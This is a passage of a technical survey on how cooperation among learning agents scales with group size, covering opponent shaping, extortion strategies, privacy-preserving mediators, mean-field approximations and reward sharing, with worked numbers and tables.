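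Souly and colleagues summarize these results somewhat inconsistently. They write in the introduction that shaping consistently led to higher welfare than naive learning, but in the caption to the main results that both shaping methods failed to find better outcomes than naive learning as the number of players increased. The experiments used only five seeds and three group sizes, so they provide evidence of a decline in these games but can't establish how fast it would continue.

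Extra shapers were useful in snowdrift because only one agent has to cooperate, and several shapers could more easily get a naive learner to do it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a majority of shapers exploited the few remaining naive learners too heavily. When two out of three agents had to cooperate, two shapers managed to coordinate, with one cooperating and the other taking advantage. Shapers failed to coordinate when there were more agents or more shapers.

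In these experiments, each group of shapers trained only with its own members, and the evolutionary method selected the group as a whole. Independent agents would lack these advantages, so shapers that had not trained together might have even more trouble coordinating.

Souly and colleagues point out that more agents don't always make cooperation harder to find. In the commons game, at least three agents had to cooperate in both the four-agent and five-agent versions. If each agent cooperates with probability 1/2, at least three cooperate 31% of the time when there are four agents and 50% of the time when there are five.

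But reaching the threshold by chance doesn't give an agent a reason to cooperate. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 3, and reaching the threshold raises it by 5, so cooperating raises its expected payoff only if its chance of being decisive is more than 60%. If the others cooperate at random, this chance is 50% with three agents and 37.5% with four or five. Naive learners that start from random play therefore begin by learning to defect in all three versions. With 31 agents and a majority threshold, random play would still reach the threshold half the time, but each agent would be decisive only 14% of the time.

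### Why one agent has less leverage in a larger group

A shaper can influence what another agent learns only by changing that agent's payoffs. Research on zero-determinant strategies shows the limits of this influence. Press and Dyson showed in 2012 that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one player can enforce a linear relation between both players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. For instance, it can ensure that its gain over the mutual-defection payoff is three times the other player's, which is called extortion. The other player still earns more by cooperating more, so a naive learner learns to do so, even though most of the benefit goes to the extorter.

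Hilbe and colleagues extended these strategies to groups in 2014, and Pan and colleagues studied them in the repeated public goods game in 2015. Two extreme cases determine how much one agent can control in that game.

Suppose first that a shaper wants to fix the average payoff of the other agents at some value. If the others all keep their money, the shaper's contributions can give them at most r/N each. If they all contribute, they get at least r(N − 1)/N − 1 each, even if the shaper never contributes. The shaper can hold them to the same payoff in both cases only if the first figure is at least as large as the second, which requires

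$$r\le\frac{N}{N-2}$$

With r = 2, this is possible in groups of up to four. With thirty agents, r would have to be below about 1.07.

Even in large groups, a shaper can extort the others on average. The highest ratio it can enforce between its own payoff and their average payoff is the ratio it would get by contributing nothing while all the others contributed. With r = 2, that ratio is 4 for three agents, 2.25 for ten and 2.07 for thirty.

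Each co-player tries to maximize its own payoff, not the average payoff of all co-players. With two agents, there is only one co-player, so these are the same and the extorter directly controls what that agent gains by cooperating. In a larger group, a co-player can free-ride on the others, and the extorter's response is spread across all of them.

One zero-determinant strategy matches the average contribution rate of the others. If one co-player stops contributing, the shaper's rate falls by 1/(N − 1), which costs that co-player r/(N(N − 1)) per round. A harsher shaper contributes only if everyone else contributed in the previous round, so a single free-rider loses the shaper's whole contribution, worth r/N. The table compares both losses with what a co-player saves by keeping its money, for r = 2 and a group in which all the others contribute:

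| Agents | Saved by keeping | Lost if the shaper matches the average | Lost if the shaper requires everyone to contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.022 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.0023 | 0.067 |

The most a shaper can do to punish a co-player is withhold its whole contribution. So if the other agents don't react to one another, a lone shaper can't make contributing worthwhile for them once N exceeds 2r, however much computation it has. Several shapers making the same threat could succeed, but at r = 2 this would take 4 of 10 agents, or 14 of 30.

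In the prisoner's dilemma that Souly and colleagues used, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and a shaper's cooperation raises each co-player's payoff by 2, regardless of N. But a shaper that matches its co-players' average cooperation rewards a single co-player's cooperation with only 2/(N − 1). This just offsets the loss with three agents and offsets half of it with five. If the shaper instead requires everyone to cooperate, the threat is strong enough, but the co-players may never discover the reward. Four naive learners exploring at random all cooperate in one round out of 16, and 29 do so in one out of about 537 million. The decline that Souly and colleagues observed fits these calculations, though they didn't test this explanation.

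### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, replaced derivatives of other agents' learning with a much cheaper calculation. The advantage of an action is how much more an agent can expect to earn after taking it than it would on average. Write $A_t^i$ for agent i's advantage in round t. The N-agent version of the method adjusts it to

$$A_t^i+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k^i\Big)\sum_{j\ne i}A_t^j$$

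where γ discounts distant rounds and β sets the strength of shaping. The sum in brackets measures how well things have recently gone for agent i. If it is positive, the agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that benefit the others. If it is negative, the agent becomes less likely to do so. In the two-agent prisoner's dilemma, this produces behaviour close to tit-for-tat.

The formula has one term per co-player and no second derivatives, so the computation it requires grows modestly with N. The agent still has to estimate every other agent's advantages. It also treats the others as a group, because the bracketed term is the same for all of them. An agent that loses money to one free-rider becomes less likely to help everyone, including those who cooperated. This brings back the weak individual incentives of large groups.

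Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues tested the method in a seven-agent game in which apples stop growing back if agents pick too many. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two agents that exploited the supply. On a scale where 0 is a random agent's score and 1 is the score of a reference agent trained to exploit, the five copies averaged 1.63, compared with 0.94 for the best alternative. The researchers reported the best of ten training runs, so the typical result may be lower. They tested only one group size, so the experiment doesn't show how performance changes with more agents.

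*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence about what happens as the number of agents grows. It simulates companies that can spend money to reduce climate risk and investors that choose which companies to fund. The simulated groups ranged from one company and one investor to ten agents, with the same initial capital. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment reached high total wealth in every group of more than two. Agents trained to maximise everyone's summed rewards did well only in groups of up to four.

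This is the most encouraging result for shaping in larger groups, but the agents weren't learning independently. All companies shared one set of parameters, all investors shared another, and training was centralised. A change that made one company more cooperative therefore did the same for every company. The researchers report that sharing parameters made Advantage Alignment more stable. They also made spending on climate risk 70 times as effective as in the original simulation, because the original setting created hardly any dilemma.

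Some of the cooperation may also come from a side effect of training. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues point out that while an agent's policy is improving, its estimates of future reward lag behind. Most actions then look better than expected, so the bracket in the formula tends to be positive and the agent favours actions that help the others. This effect fades as the estimates catch up. The effect may matter because, at least with two agents, the shaping term is zero at a Nash equilibrium. So Advantage Alignment can keep agents from settling into mutual defection early on, but it wouldn't move them once they were exactly there.

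Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) left Advantage Alignment out of the tournaments in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* because their version of it didn't pass their checks against the published results. The problem could be with either the method or their reproduction of it.

### Cooperation without separate fast and slow learners

Weis and colleagues found a way for one agent to be both the fast learner and the slow shaper. Their agents were sequence models, networks that read the whole history of an episode before choosing each action. During training, each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without being told which it faced. To do well, it had to work out its co-player's strategy from the history and adapt within the episode. This adaptation is the fast learning, while the slow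 learning happens between episodes, when training updates the network's parameters.

They studied how this leads to cooperation in three experiments:

1. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify its co-player and move towards the best response within an episode.
2. The researchers froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, taking advantage of the way the frozen agent adapted.
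3. Two extorting agents then trained against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, first within episodes and then through parameter updates, until both cooperated.

Agents trained on the full mixture of co-players learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But if the researchers told them who they were playing, they ended up in mutual defection, apparently because they no longer needed to adapt during the episode.

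Weis and colleagues call this a scalable path to cooperation because it needs only standard training methods, but they tested it only with two agents. In a larger group, an agent would have to infer many strategies at once, and each agent's attempt at extortion would have less effect on any one co-player. It is unknown whether mutual extortion would still lead to cooperation.

Lee and colleagues trained the learning rule itself. Their method, DUOS, uses a network that takes an agent's own experience as input after each match and outputs changes to the agent's policy. Training adjusts this network to maximise the agent's payoff over a long series of matches against naive learners, copies of itself and other opponents. Once trained, the rule doesn't need the opponent's parameters, policy or rewards, though its input includes the opponent's actions.

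In the prisoner's dilemma, naive learners facing DUOS ended up cooperating in 93% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16%. When its policy was frozen after the first match to check that its learning caused this, the naive learners cooperated in just 14% of rounds. Two copies of DUOS playing each other cooperated almost all the time by the end. Across five games, DUOS had the highest average score of the methods that played them all.

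In the coin game, however, the discovered rule behaved almost exactly like an ordinary learning rule and showed no sign of shaping. Lee and colleagues suggest that they restricted the rule's form too much. All five games had two players. In the matrix games, the rule adjusts the policy separately for each possible outcome of the previous round. If it were extended directly to larger groups, the number of outcomes would grow exponentially with the number of players, as it does for LOLA.

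### Shaping among language models

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), two copies of Gemma 2, a small language model with two billion parameters, learned to play repeated games against each other. One copy, the naive learner, updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, and its prompt included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, which served as its memory of the other model's learning.

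Two naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma ended in mutual defection and earned 1 each per round. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper earned 3.96 and the naive learner earned 0.10. The naive learner had learned to cooperate with an agent that almost always defected, and did worse than if both had defected. The shaper also succeeded against opponents that began with different tendencies to cooperate.

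The same method helped both models in a stag hunt. Without a shaper, 90% of training runs ended with both choosing hare, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper, both models learned to choose stag and earned 3.96 each. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers got lasting cooperation only by changing the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) instead trains language models with Advantage Alignment to make them cooperative but hard to exploit. Its formula involves only two agents, as do the experiments by Garcia Segura and colleagues, which also limited each model to choosing between two fixed words. Models that could talk to one another might coordinate more easily, since a shaper could state its conditions instead of waiting for the others to discover them by trial and error.

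## Simplifications for large groups and what they give up

Much of the exponential growth in earlier sections comes from treating every action profile as a separate case. Many games are regular enough to make this unnecessary. In the public goods game, an agent needs to know only how many others contribute, and in a group of thousands no single agent has much effect on the others. Limiting each agent to a few neighbours also uses such regularity, and it can help learning converge. Each simplification either applies to fewer games or rules out some ways of sustaining cooperation.

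### Games with a short summary

In an aggregative game, an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and a short summary of everyone's actions. The summary is a list of d numbers, and each agent's action adds a fixed amount to each number. For drivers, the numbers could be the traffic on each road. In an anonymous game, the summary counts how many agents choose each action. Agents can still have different payoff functions, unlike in a symmetric game.

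With two actions, an anonymous game has only N + 1 possible totals. The saving is also large with five actions:

| Agents | Profiles, 2 actions | Totals, 2 actions | Profiles, 5 actions | Sets of totals, 5 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 9,765,625 | 1,001 |
| 30 | about a billion | 31 | about 9 × 10²⁰ | 46,376 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 101 | about 8 × 10⁶⁹ | about 4.6 million |

Barman and Ligett use such summaries to find an approximate correlated equilibrium whose welfare is within ε of the best. Their algorithm builds a list of profiles for the mediator to recommend:

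1. It starts with any profile. For the list so far, it calculates how much each agent would gain on average by replacing one recommended action with another, and how far average welfare falls short of a target.
2. It gives each positive gain or shortfall a weight equal to its size, and ignores the rest.
3. It looks for a profile that offsets these gains and shortfalls, and adds it to the list. The search favours profiles with high welfare in which agents would lose by disobeying in the ways that currently pay.
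4. After on the order of N²A⁴/ε² rounds, it stops. The mediator then draws a profile from the list at random and recommends it.

Step 3 requires the same kind of search that makes the best correlated equilibrium NP-hard to find in other games. In an aggregative game, the algorithm can make this search easier by fixing the total first. Suppose that exactly 12 of 30 agents will choose action 1. Each agent's payoff and its gain from switching then depend only on its own action, because a switch away from action 1 would lower the total to 11 and a switch to it would raise the total to 13. The algorithm can therefore go through the agents one at a time and store the best result so far for each running total. This takes 30 × 31 = 930 entries. Repeating it for all 31 possible totals takes 28,830 entries, compared with about a billion action profiles.

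The mediator can try several welfare targets and keep the highest one that works, so it doesn't need to know the best achievable welfare in advance.

The method is polynomial in N only if d stays fixed, because the number of possible summaries grows exponentially with d. If a group needs a separate number for each agent, the saving disappears. A small change in the summary must also have only a small effect on payoffs. Otherwise, even one number could encode a whole profile. For example, if agent i added 1/2^i to the total whenever it chose action 1, the total would determine every agent's action.

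Barman and Ligett's hardness theorem still applies to games without such a summary, and finding the exact welfare-maximizing profile can be NP-hard even in aggregative games. A fast search also doesn't create incentives that the game lacks, so it wouldn't lead players to contribute in the public goods game.

### Mediators when no agent matters much

*Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) studies games in which one agent's action can change another's payoff by at most a small amount λ. In the public goods game, λ is r/N. With r = 2, that is 0.067 for thirty agents and 0.002 for a thousand.

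Their mediator can only recommend actions, and it doesn't know the agents' types. It could ask for the types, compute an equilibrium and recommend it. But an agent might then do better by staying out, because the mediator could compute a completely different equilibrium without it. An agent whose actions hardly affect anyone can still have a large effect through its report.

Kearns and colleagues prevent this with a condition they call joint differential privacy. Let $M_{-i}$ be the mediator's recommendations to everyone except agent i. For any two reports $\tau_i$ and $\tau_i'$ from agent i, any reports $\tau_{-i}$ from the others, and any set B of possible recommendations,

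$$\Pr[M_{-i}(\tau_i,\tau_{-i})\in B]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M_{-i}(\tau_i',\tau_{-i})\in B]+\delta$$

Staying out counts as a report. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an agent's report can change the probability of any set of recommendations to the others by a factor of at most 1.105. The agent's own recommendation can depend on its report as much as needed to suit that agent.

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this condition makes following the mediator nearly optimal:

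1. The mediator recommends an approximate equilibrium, so an agent that takes part gains at most a small amount η by disobeying.
2. If the agent stays out, the others receive recommendations from almost the same distribution. This adds at most ε + δ to what it could gain.
3. The mediator fails to find an approximate equilibrium with probability β, which adds at most β.

To find such an equilibrium, the mediator simulates no-regret learners and adds random noise to the payoffs they see. The noise hides how much any one agent's type affected the others' simulated learning. More rounds of simulation make the equilibrium more accurate but reveal more about each agent, so the mediator must add more noise in each round.

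In a larger group each agent has less influence to hide, so less noise is enough. If λ is proportional to 1/N, an agent's possible gain from not following the mediator is at most about

$$\frac{\sqrt{A\log N}}{N^{1/4}}$$

up to constants and further logarithms. Following the mediator therefore becomes safer as the group grows, though slowly. Halving the bound takes about sixteen times as many agents. Kearns and colleagues also prove that in general no mediator with this kind of privacy can reduce the equilibrium's error below order $1/\sqrt{N\log N}$.

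The guarantee for general large games assumes that the mediator can check the types of the agents that take part. Otherwise an agent might lie about its type to get a more informative recommendation. In one example, the mediator flips a coin to send one agent to the beach or the mountains. A second agent earns 1/2 for going to the beach, plus 1 for matching the first agent. If it reports this honestly, the mediator tells it to go to the beach, and it earns 1 on average. If it claims that it wants to avoid the first agent, the mediator tells it to go where the first agent isn't going. It can then do the opposite, always match, and earn 5/4 on average.

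The lie works because the second agent's recommendation reveals what the first will do. A Nash equilibrium avoids this because agents randomize independently. For congestion games, Kearns and colleagues construct a mediator that finds an approximate Nash equilibrium without needing to check agents' reports. The mediator simulates agents that switch to better routes while seeing only noisy counts of the traffic. Whether such mediators exist for all large games is an open question.

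The mediator in Kearns and colleagues' scheme can't select which equilibrium it finds, so the outcome can have low welfare. Joint differential privacy also conflicts with the threats that sustain cooperation in social dilemmas. In the ten-agent public goods game with r = 2, a mediator that acts for its members must lower its contribution probability from 1 to 0.56 when one agent withdraws. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the privacy condition would keep this probability above 0.90, so an agent would gain by free-riding.

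### Coordinating through a short broadcast

A coordinator that has found a good outcome must still tell the agents what to do. *Coordination Complexity* (Cummings, Ligett and colleagues, 2018) examines how long a public message must be if each agent combines it with its own private information. The main example assigns N agents to k types of goods in limited supply, where each agent knows which goods it would accept. Listing every agent's assignment takes about N log₂ k bits. Cummings and colleagues prove that a message of order k log N bits is enough to serve nearly as many agents as possible, and that the length must grow at least in proportion to k.

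For a million agents and 100 types of goods, the list takes about 6.6 million bits, while k log₂ N is about 2,000 bits. The saving depends on many agents wanting the same type of good. If every good is unique, the message must grow in proportion to N.

The message works like a list of prices, one for each type of good. Ordinary prices can leave too many ties. If 100 agents would accept either of two goods, with 50 units of each available, all 100 might choose the same good at equal prices. Cummings and colleagues therefore add a small term to the coordinator's objective that makes the solution unique, and publish the prices for this adjusted problem. In the example, if the solution were an even split, each agent would flip a coin. On average, about 4 of 100 agents would then miss out, or about 40 of 10,000, so the share shrinks as the group grows.

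This result concerns only the length of the message. The coordinator must already know every agent's information and have computed the solution, and the agents must follow the instructions even if they could gain by doing something else.

Prices can also give agents a reason to be honest. In *Uniform-Price Mechanism Design for a Large Population of Dynamic Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2015) study a coordinator that collects bids and charges everyone the same price per unit, unlike VCG, which can charge each agent a different amount. If no single bid can move the price by more than a small amount, an agent's gain from lying is at most proportional to that amount. They expect one bid's influence to fade as the population grows, but whether this happens depends on the market.

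### Replacing the others with an average

Mean-field methods replace the other agents with a population distribution, the share of agents in each state. An agent's reward and next state then depend only on its own state, its own action and this distribution, so the size of the problem doesn't grow with the number of agents. A policy is a mean-field equilibrium if it is a best response to the distribution that results when every agent uses it.

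In a finite group the actual shares fluctuate around the distribution. If each agent independently contributes with probability 1/2, the share that contributes typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.09 with thirty agents, 0.05 with a hundred and 0.005 with ten thousand. The typical deviation shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$.

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, worked out what this means for incentives when all agents face the same rules. Suppose that N agents use the mean-field equilibrium for H steps, and that small changes in the distribution have proportionally small effects. The most any agent can gain by deviating is then at most of order

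$$\frac{H^2}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

L limits how much one step can magnify a difference between two population distributions. At L = 1, the second fraction becomes H and the bound is of order $H^3/\sqrt N$, so keeping the same bound over twice as many steps requires 64 times as many agents. At L = 2, each additional step requires about four times as many agents.

Yardim and colleagues also prove that some games do need exponentially many agents. In their example, each agent ends up on the left or the right every two steps, and is much more likely to go right if slightly more than half of the agents were there before. An infinite population that starts evenly split stays evenly split. In a finite group, chance produces an imbalance of order $1/\sqrt N$, which grows about fivefold every two steps until all agents are on the same side. Ignoring constants, this takes about nine steps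 with a million agents and thirteen with a billion.

The mean-field policy is a poor response once the agents have gathered on one side. Unless N is at least of order $2^H$, the amount an agent can gain by deviating grows in proportion to H. The finite game isn't necessarily difficult, since the proof suggests that another fixed policy leaves agents little to gain per step by deviating over a long horizon, but the mean-field calculation doesn't find that policy.

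A similar problem arises when there is no fixed final step and agents discount future rewards by a factor γ per step. If γ is 0.9, making the lower bound on the possible gain ten times smaller takes about four million times as many agents, whereas an error of $1/\sqrt N$ would shrink that much with only a hundred times as many.

A mean-field game can also be hard to solve even when it approximates the finite game well. For games with a fixed number of steps, the results that Yardim and colleagues prove or summarise give this picture:

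| Assumptions | Error with N agents | Finding an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Others don't affect an agent's movements, and crowding makes states less attractive | at most order $H^3/\sqrt N$ | known methods converge |
| Others don't affect an agent's movements | at most order $H^3/\sqrt N$ | PPAD-complete |
| Others can affect an agent's movements | can stay large unless N is exponential in H | at least as hard |

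If the game has no fixed final step, even finding a population distribution that stays the same under a given policy can be PPAD-complete. Many algorithms avoid these difficulties by rewarding agents for randomizing, but this changes the equilibrium they find.

The crowding condition in the first row suits drivers who want to avoid traffic, but it excludes games like the stag hunt, where agents want to do what the others do. *Computing and Learning Stationary Mean Field Equilibria with Low-Dimensional Interactions* (Light, 2025) replaces this condition with an assumption similar to the one in aggregative games, that agents affect one another only through a few functions of the population distribution. Under this assumption, the paper's algorithms converge to an equilibrium.

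Other work has relaxed the assumption that agents are identical and act at the same time. *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yardim and He, 2024) extends the method to games that are only approximately symmetric. In some of these games, agents can learn an approximate equilibrium, but the asymmetry causes an error that more samples cannot remove. The number of samples needed to reduce the rest of the error to $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes 64 times as many. *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (2026) proves that the $1/\sqrt N$ bound can hold even if only some agents act at each step, provided that differences in the population fade over time.

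*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) applies the approach to learning from recorded data and aims to handle thousands of agents. Its bound on how much an agent can gain by deviating has one part for errors in solving the mean-field game and another for the finite number of agents, so a larger group reduces only the second.

A principal can also use a mean-field game to design incentives. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* proves that the agents' possible gain from deviating and the error in the principal's objective both shrink as $1/\sqrt N$ if small changes have proportionally small effects. It proves the same rate for a class of sequential auctions, even though a slightly higher bid can abruptly change who wins. Its algorithm simulates how a population would learn under a given rule, then calculates how a small change to the rule would alter the result.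 The principal therefore doesn't have to train N separate agents for every rule it tries.

*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) considers a principal that must learn about the game while paying the agents. If the agents have no rewards of their own, the principal's total payments grow more slowly than the number of rounds. If the agents have unknown rewards, the principal's performance is guaranteed only relative to a baseline strategy, which may not be the best one. The paper leaves open the case where the population affects agents' movements, and the mean-field approximation can also fail in that case.

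Mean-field methods average out information about individual agents, which reciprocity and a mediator's threats both depend on. For cooperation, this loss is more basic than the loss of accuracy. In the games that Yardim and colleagues study, an agent's policy depends only on its own state and the time, so it can't react when another agent defects. A single agent's deviation also doesn't change the mean-field distribution, so a mean-field agent in the public goods game would have no incentive to contribute.

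### Sharing rewards without a central coordinator

Gemp and colleagues avoid central coordination, partly because the whole system can fail if the coordinator fails. They also argue that the coordinator's task becomes intractable in large populations, though whether it does depends on the game. In aggregative games, a central algorithm that knows the agents' payoffs can find a good equilibrium in polynomial time.

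Their method, D3C, lets agents pass on shares of their losses, where a loss is a negative reward. If $f_j$ is agent j's original loss and $w_{ji}$ is the share that it passes to agent i, agent i learns to minimise

$$g_i=\sum_j w_{ji}f_j$$

Each agent's shares, including the share it keeps, add up to 1, so the group's total loss stays the same. Agents start by keeping 99% of their own losses.

D3C adjusts the shares to reduce the price of anarchy, which is the total loss in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total loss. Calculating this ratio for a whole game is generally intractable, so Gemp and colleagues consider only the strategies along the agents' next learning step. For a sufficiently small step of size Δt, the local ratio is approximately at most the largest of the agents' values of

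$$\rho_i=1+\Delta t\left[\frac{d}{dt}\log g_i+\frac{\lVert\nabla_i g_i\rVert^2}{\bar\mu\,g_i}\right]_+$$

The first term in the brackets is positive if agent i's mixed loss is rising as everyone learns. The second is large if agent i could quickly reduce that loss by changing its own strategy. The constant $\bar\mu$ is a setting of the method, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero.

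To reduce this bound exactly, an agent would have to differentiate through all the others' losses. The reinforcement learning version uses trial and error instead. Each agent makes a small random change to its shares and keeps it for a number of training steps. If its results get worse, it moves its shares in the opposite direction. Otherwise it restores the shares it had before the trial.

Agents need to broadcast only their rewards, but a group of thirty still must learn 900 shares. Each trial tests just one random direction for an agent's N shares, so agents in larger groups may need more trials.

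Gemp and colleagues tested D3C in five settings:

| Setting | Agents | Result with D3C |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic network | 4 | Average total travel time came close to the optimum |
| Prisoner's dilemma with continuous strategies | 10 | Agents reached the optimum |
| Escaping a predator | 2 | Total reward approached the maximum |
| Coin game | 2 | Total reward came close to that of fully cooperative training |
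| Cleaning a river so that apples grow | 5 | Total and individual rewards were higher than without sharing |

In the traffic network, adding a shortcut raises every driver's travel time from 65 to 80 minutes in equilibrium, because each driver gains by taking it whatever the others do. Drivers trained with D3C learned to avoid most of this loss. In the river game, agents trained to maximise total reward split into two that cleaned and three that ate apples, while D3C agents took turns and all earned something. In the coin game, though, D3C agents sometimes returned to defection for a while before cooperating again.

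The largest group had only ten agents, and the experiments with that group and with the traffic network both used exact gradients. The trial-and-error version, which is meant to scale, was tested with at most five agents. The ten-agent dilemma was also mild, since selfish learners' total loss was only 11% above the optimum. Gemp and colleagues suggest that very large groups could share rewards with randomly chosen agents or keep most shares at zero, but they leave this to future work.

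Ivanov and colleagues object that sharing rewards can leave agents open to defectors. The public goods game shows why this problem could become worse in a larger group. If all agents divide their weight in the same way, an agent gains by contributing only if it puts a total weight of more than 1 − r/N on the others' payoffs. With thirty agents and r = 2, that threshold is 0.93. An agent that met it would care so little about its own payoff that it would keep contributing even if many of the others stopped.

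D3C agents start almost selfish and change their shares only after their losses have risen, which may limit how far a defector can exploit them. But the method guarantees only that sharing leaves the group's total reward unchanged, so an individual agent may not benefit from taking part. Gemp and colleagues prove that the outcome is a Nash equilibrium only under narrow conditions.
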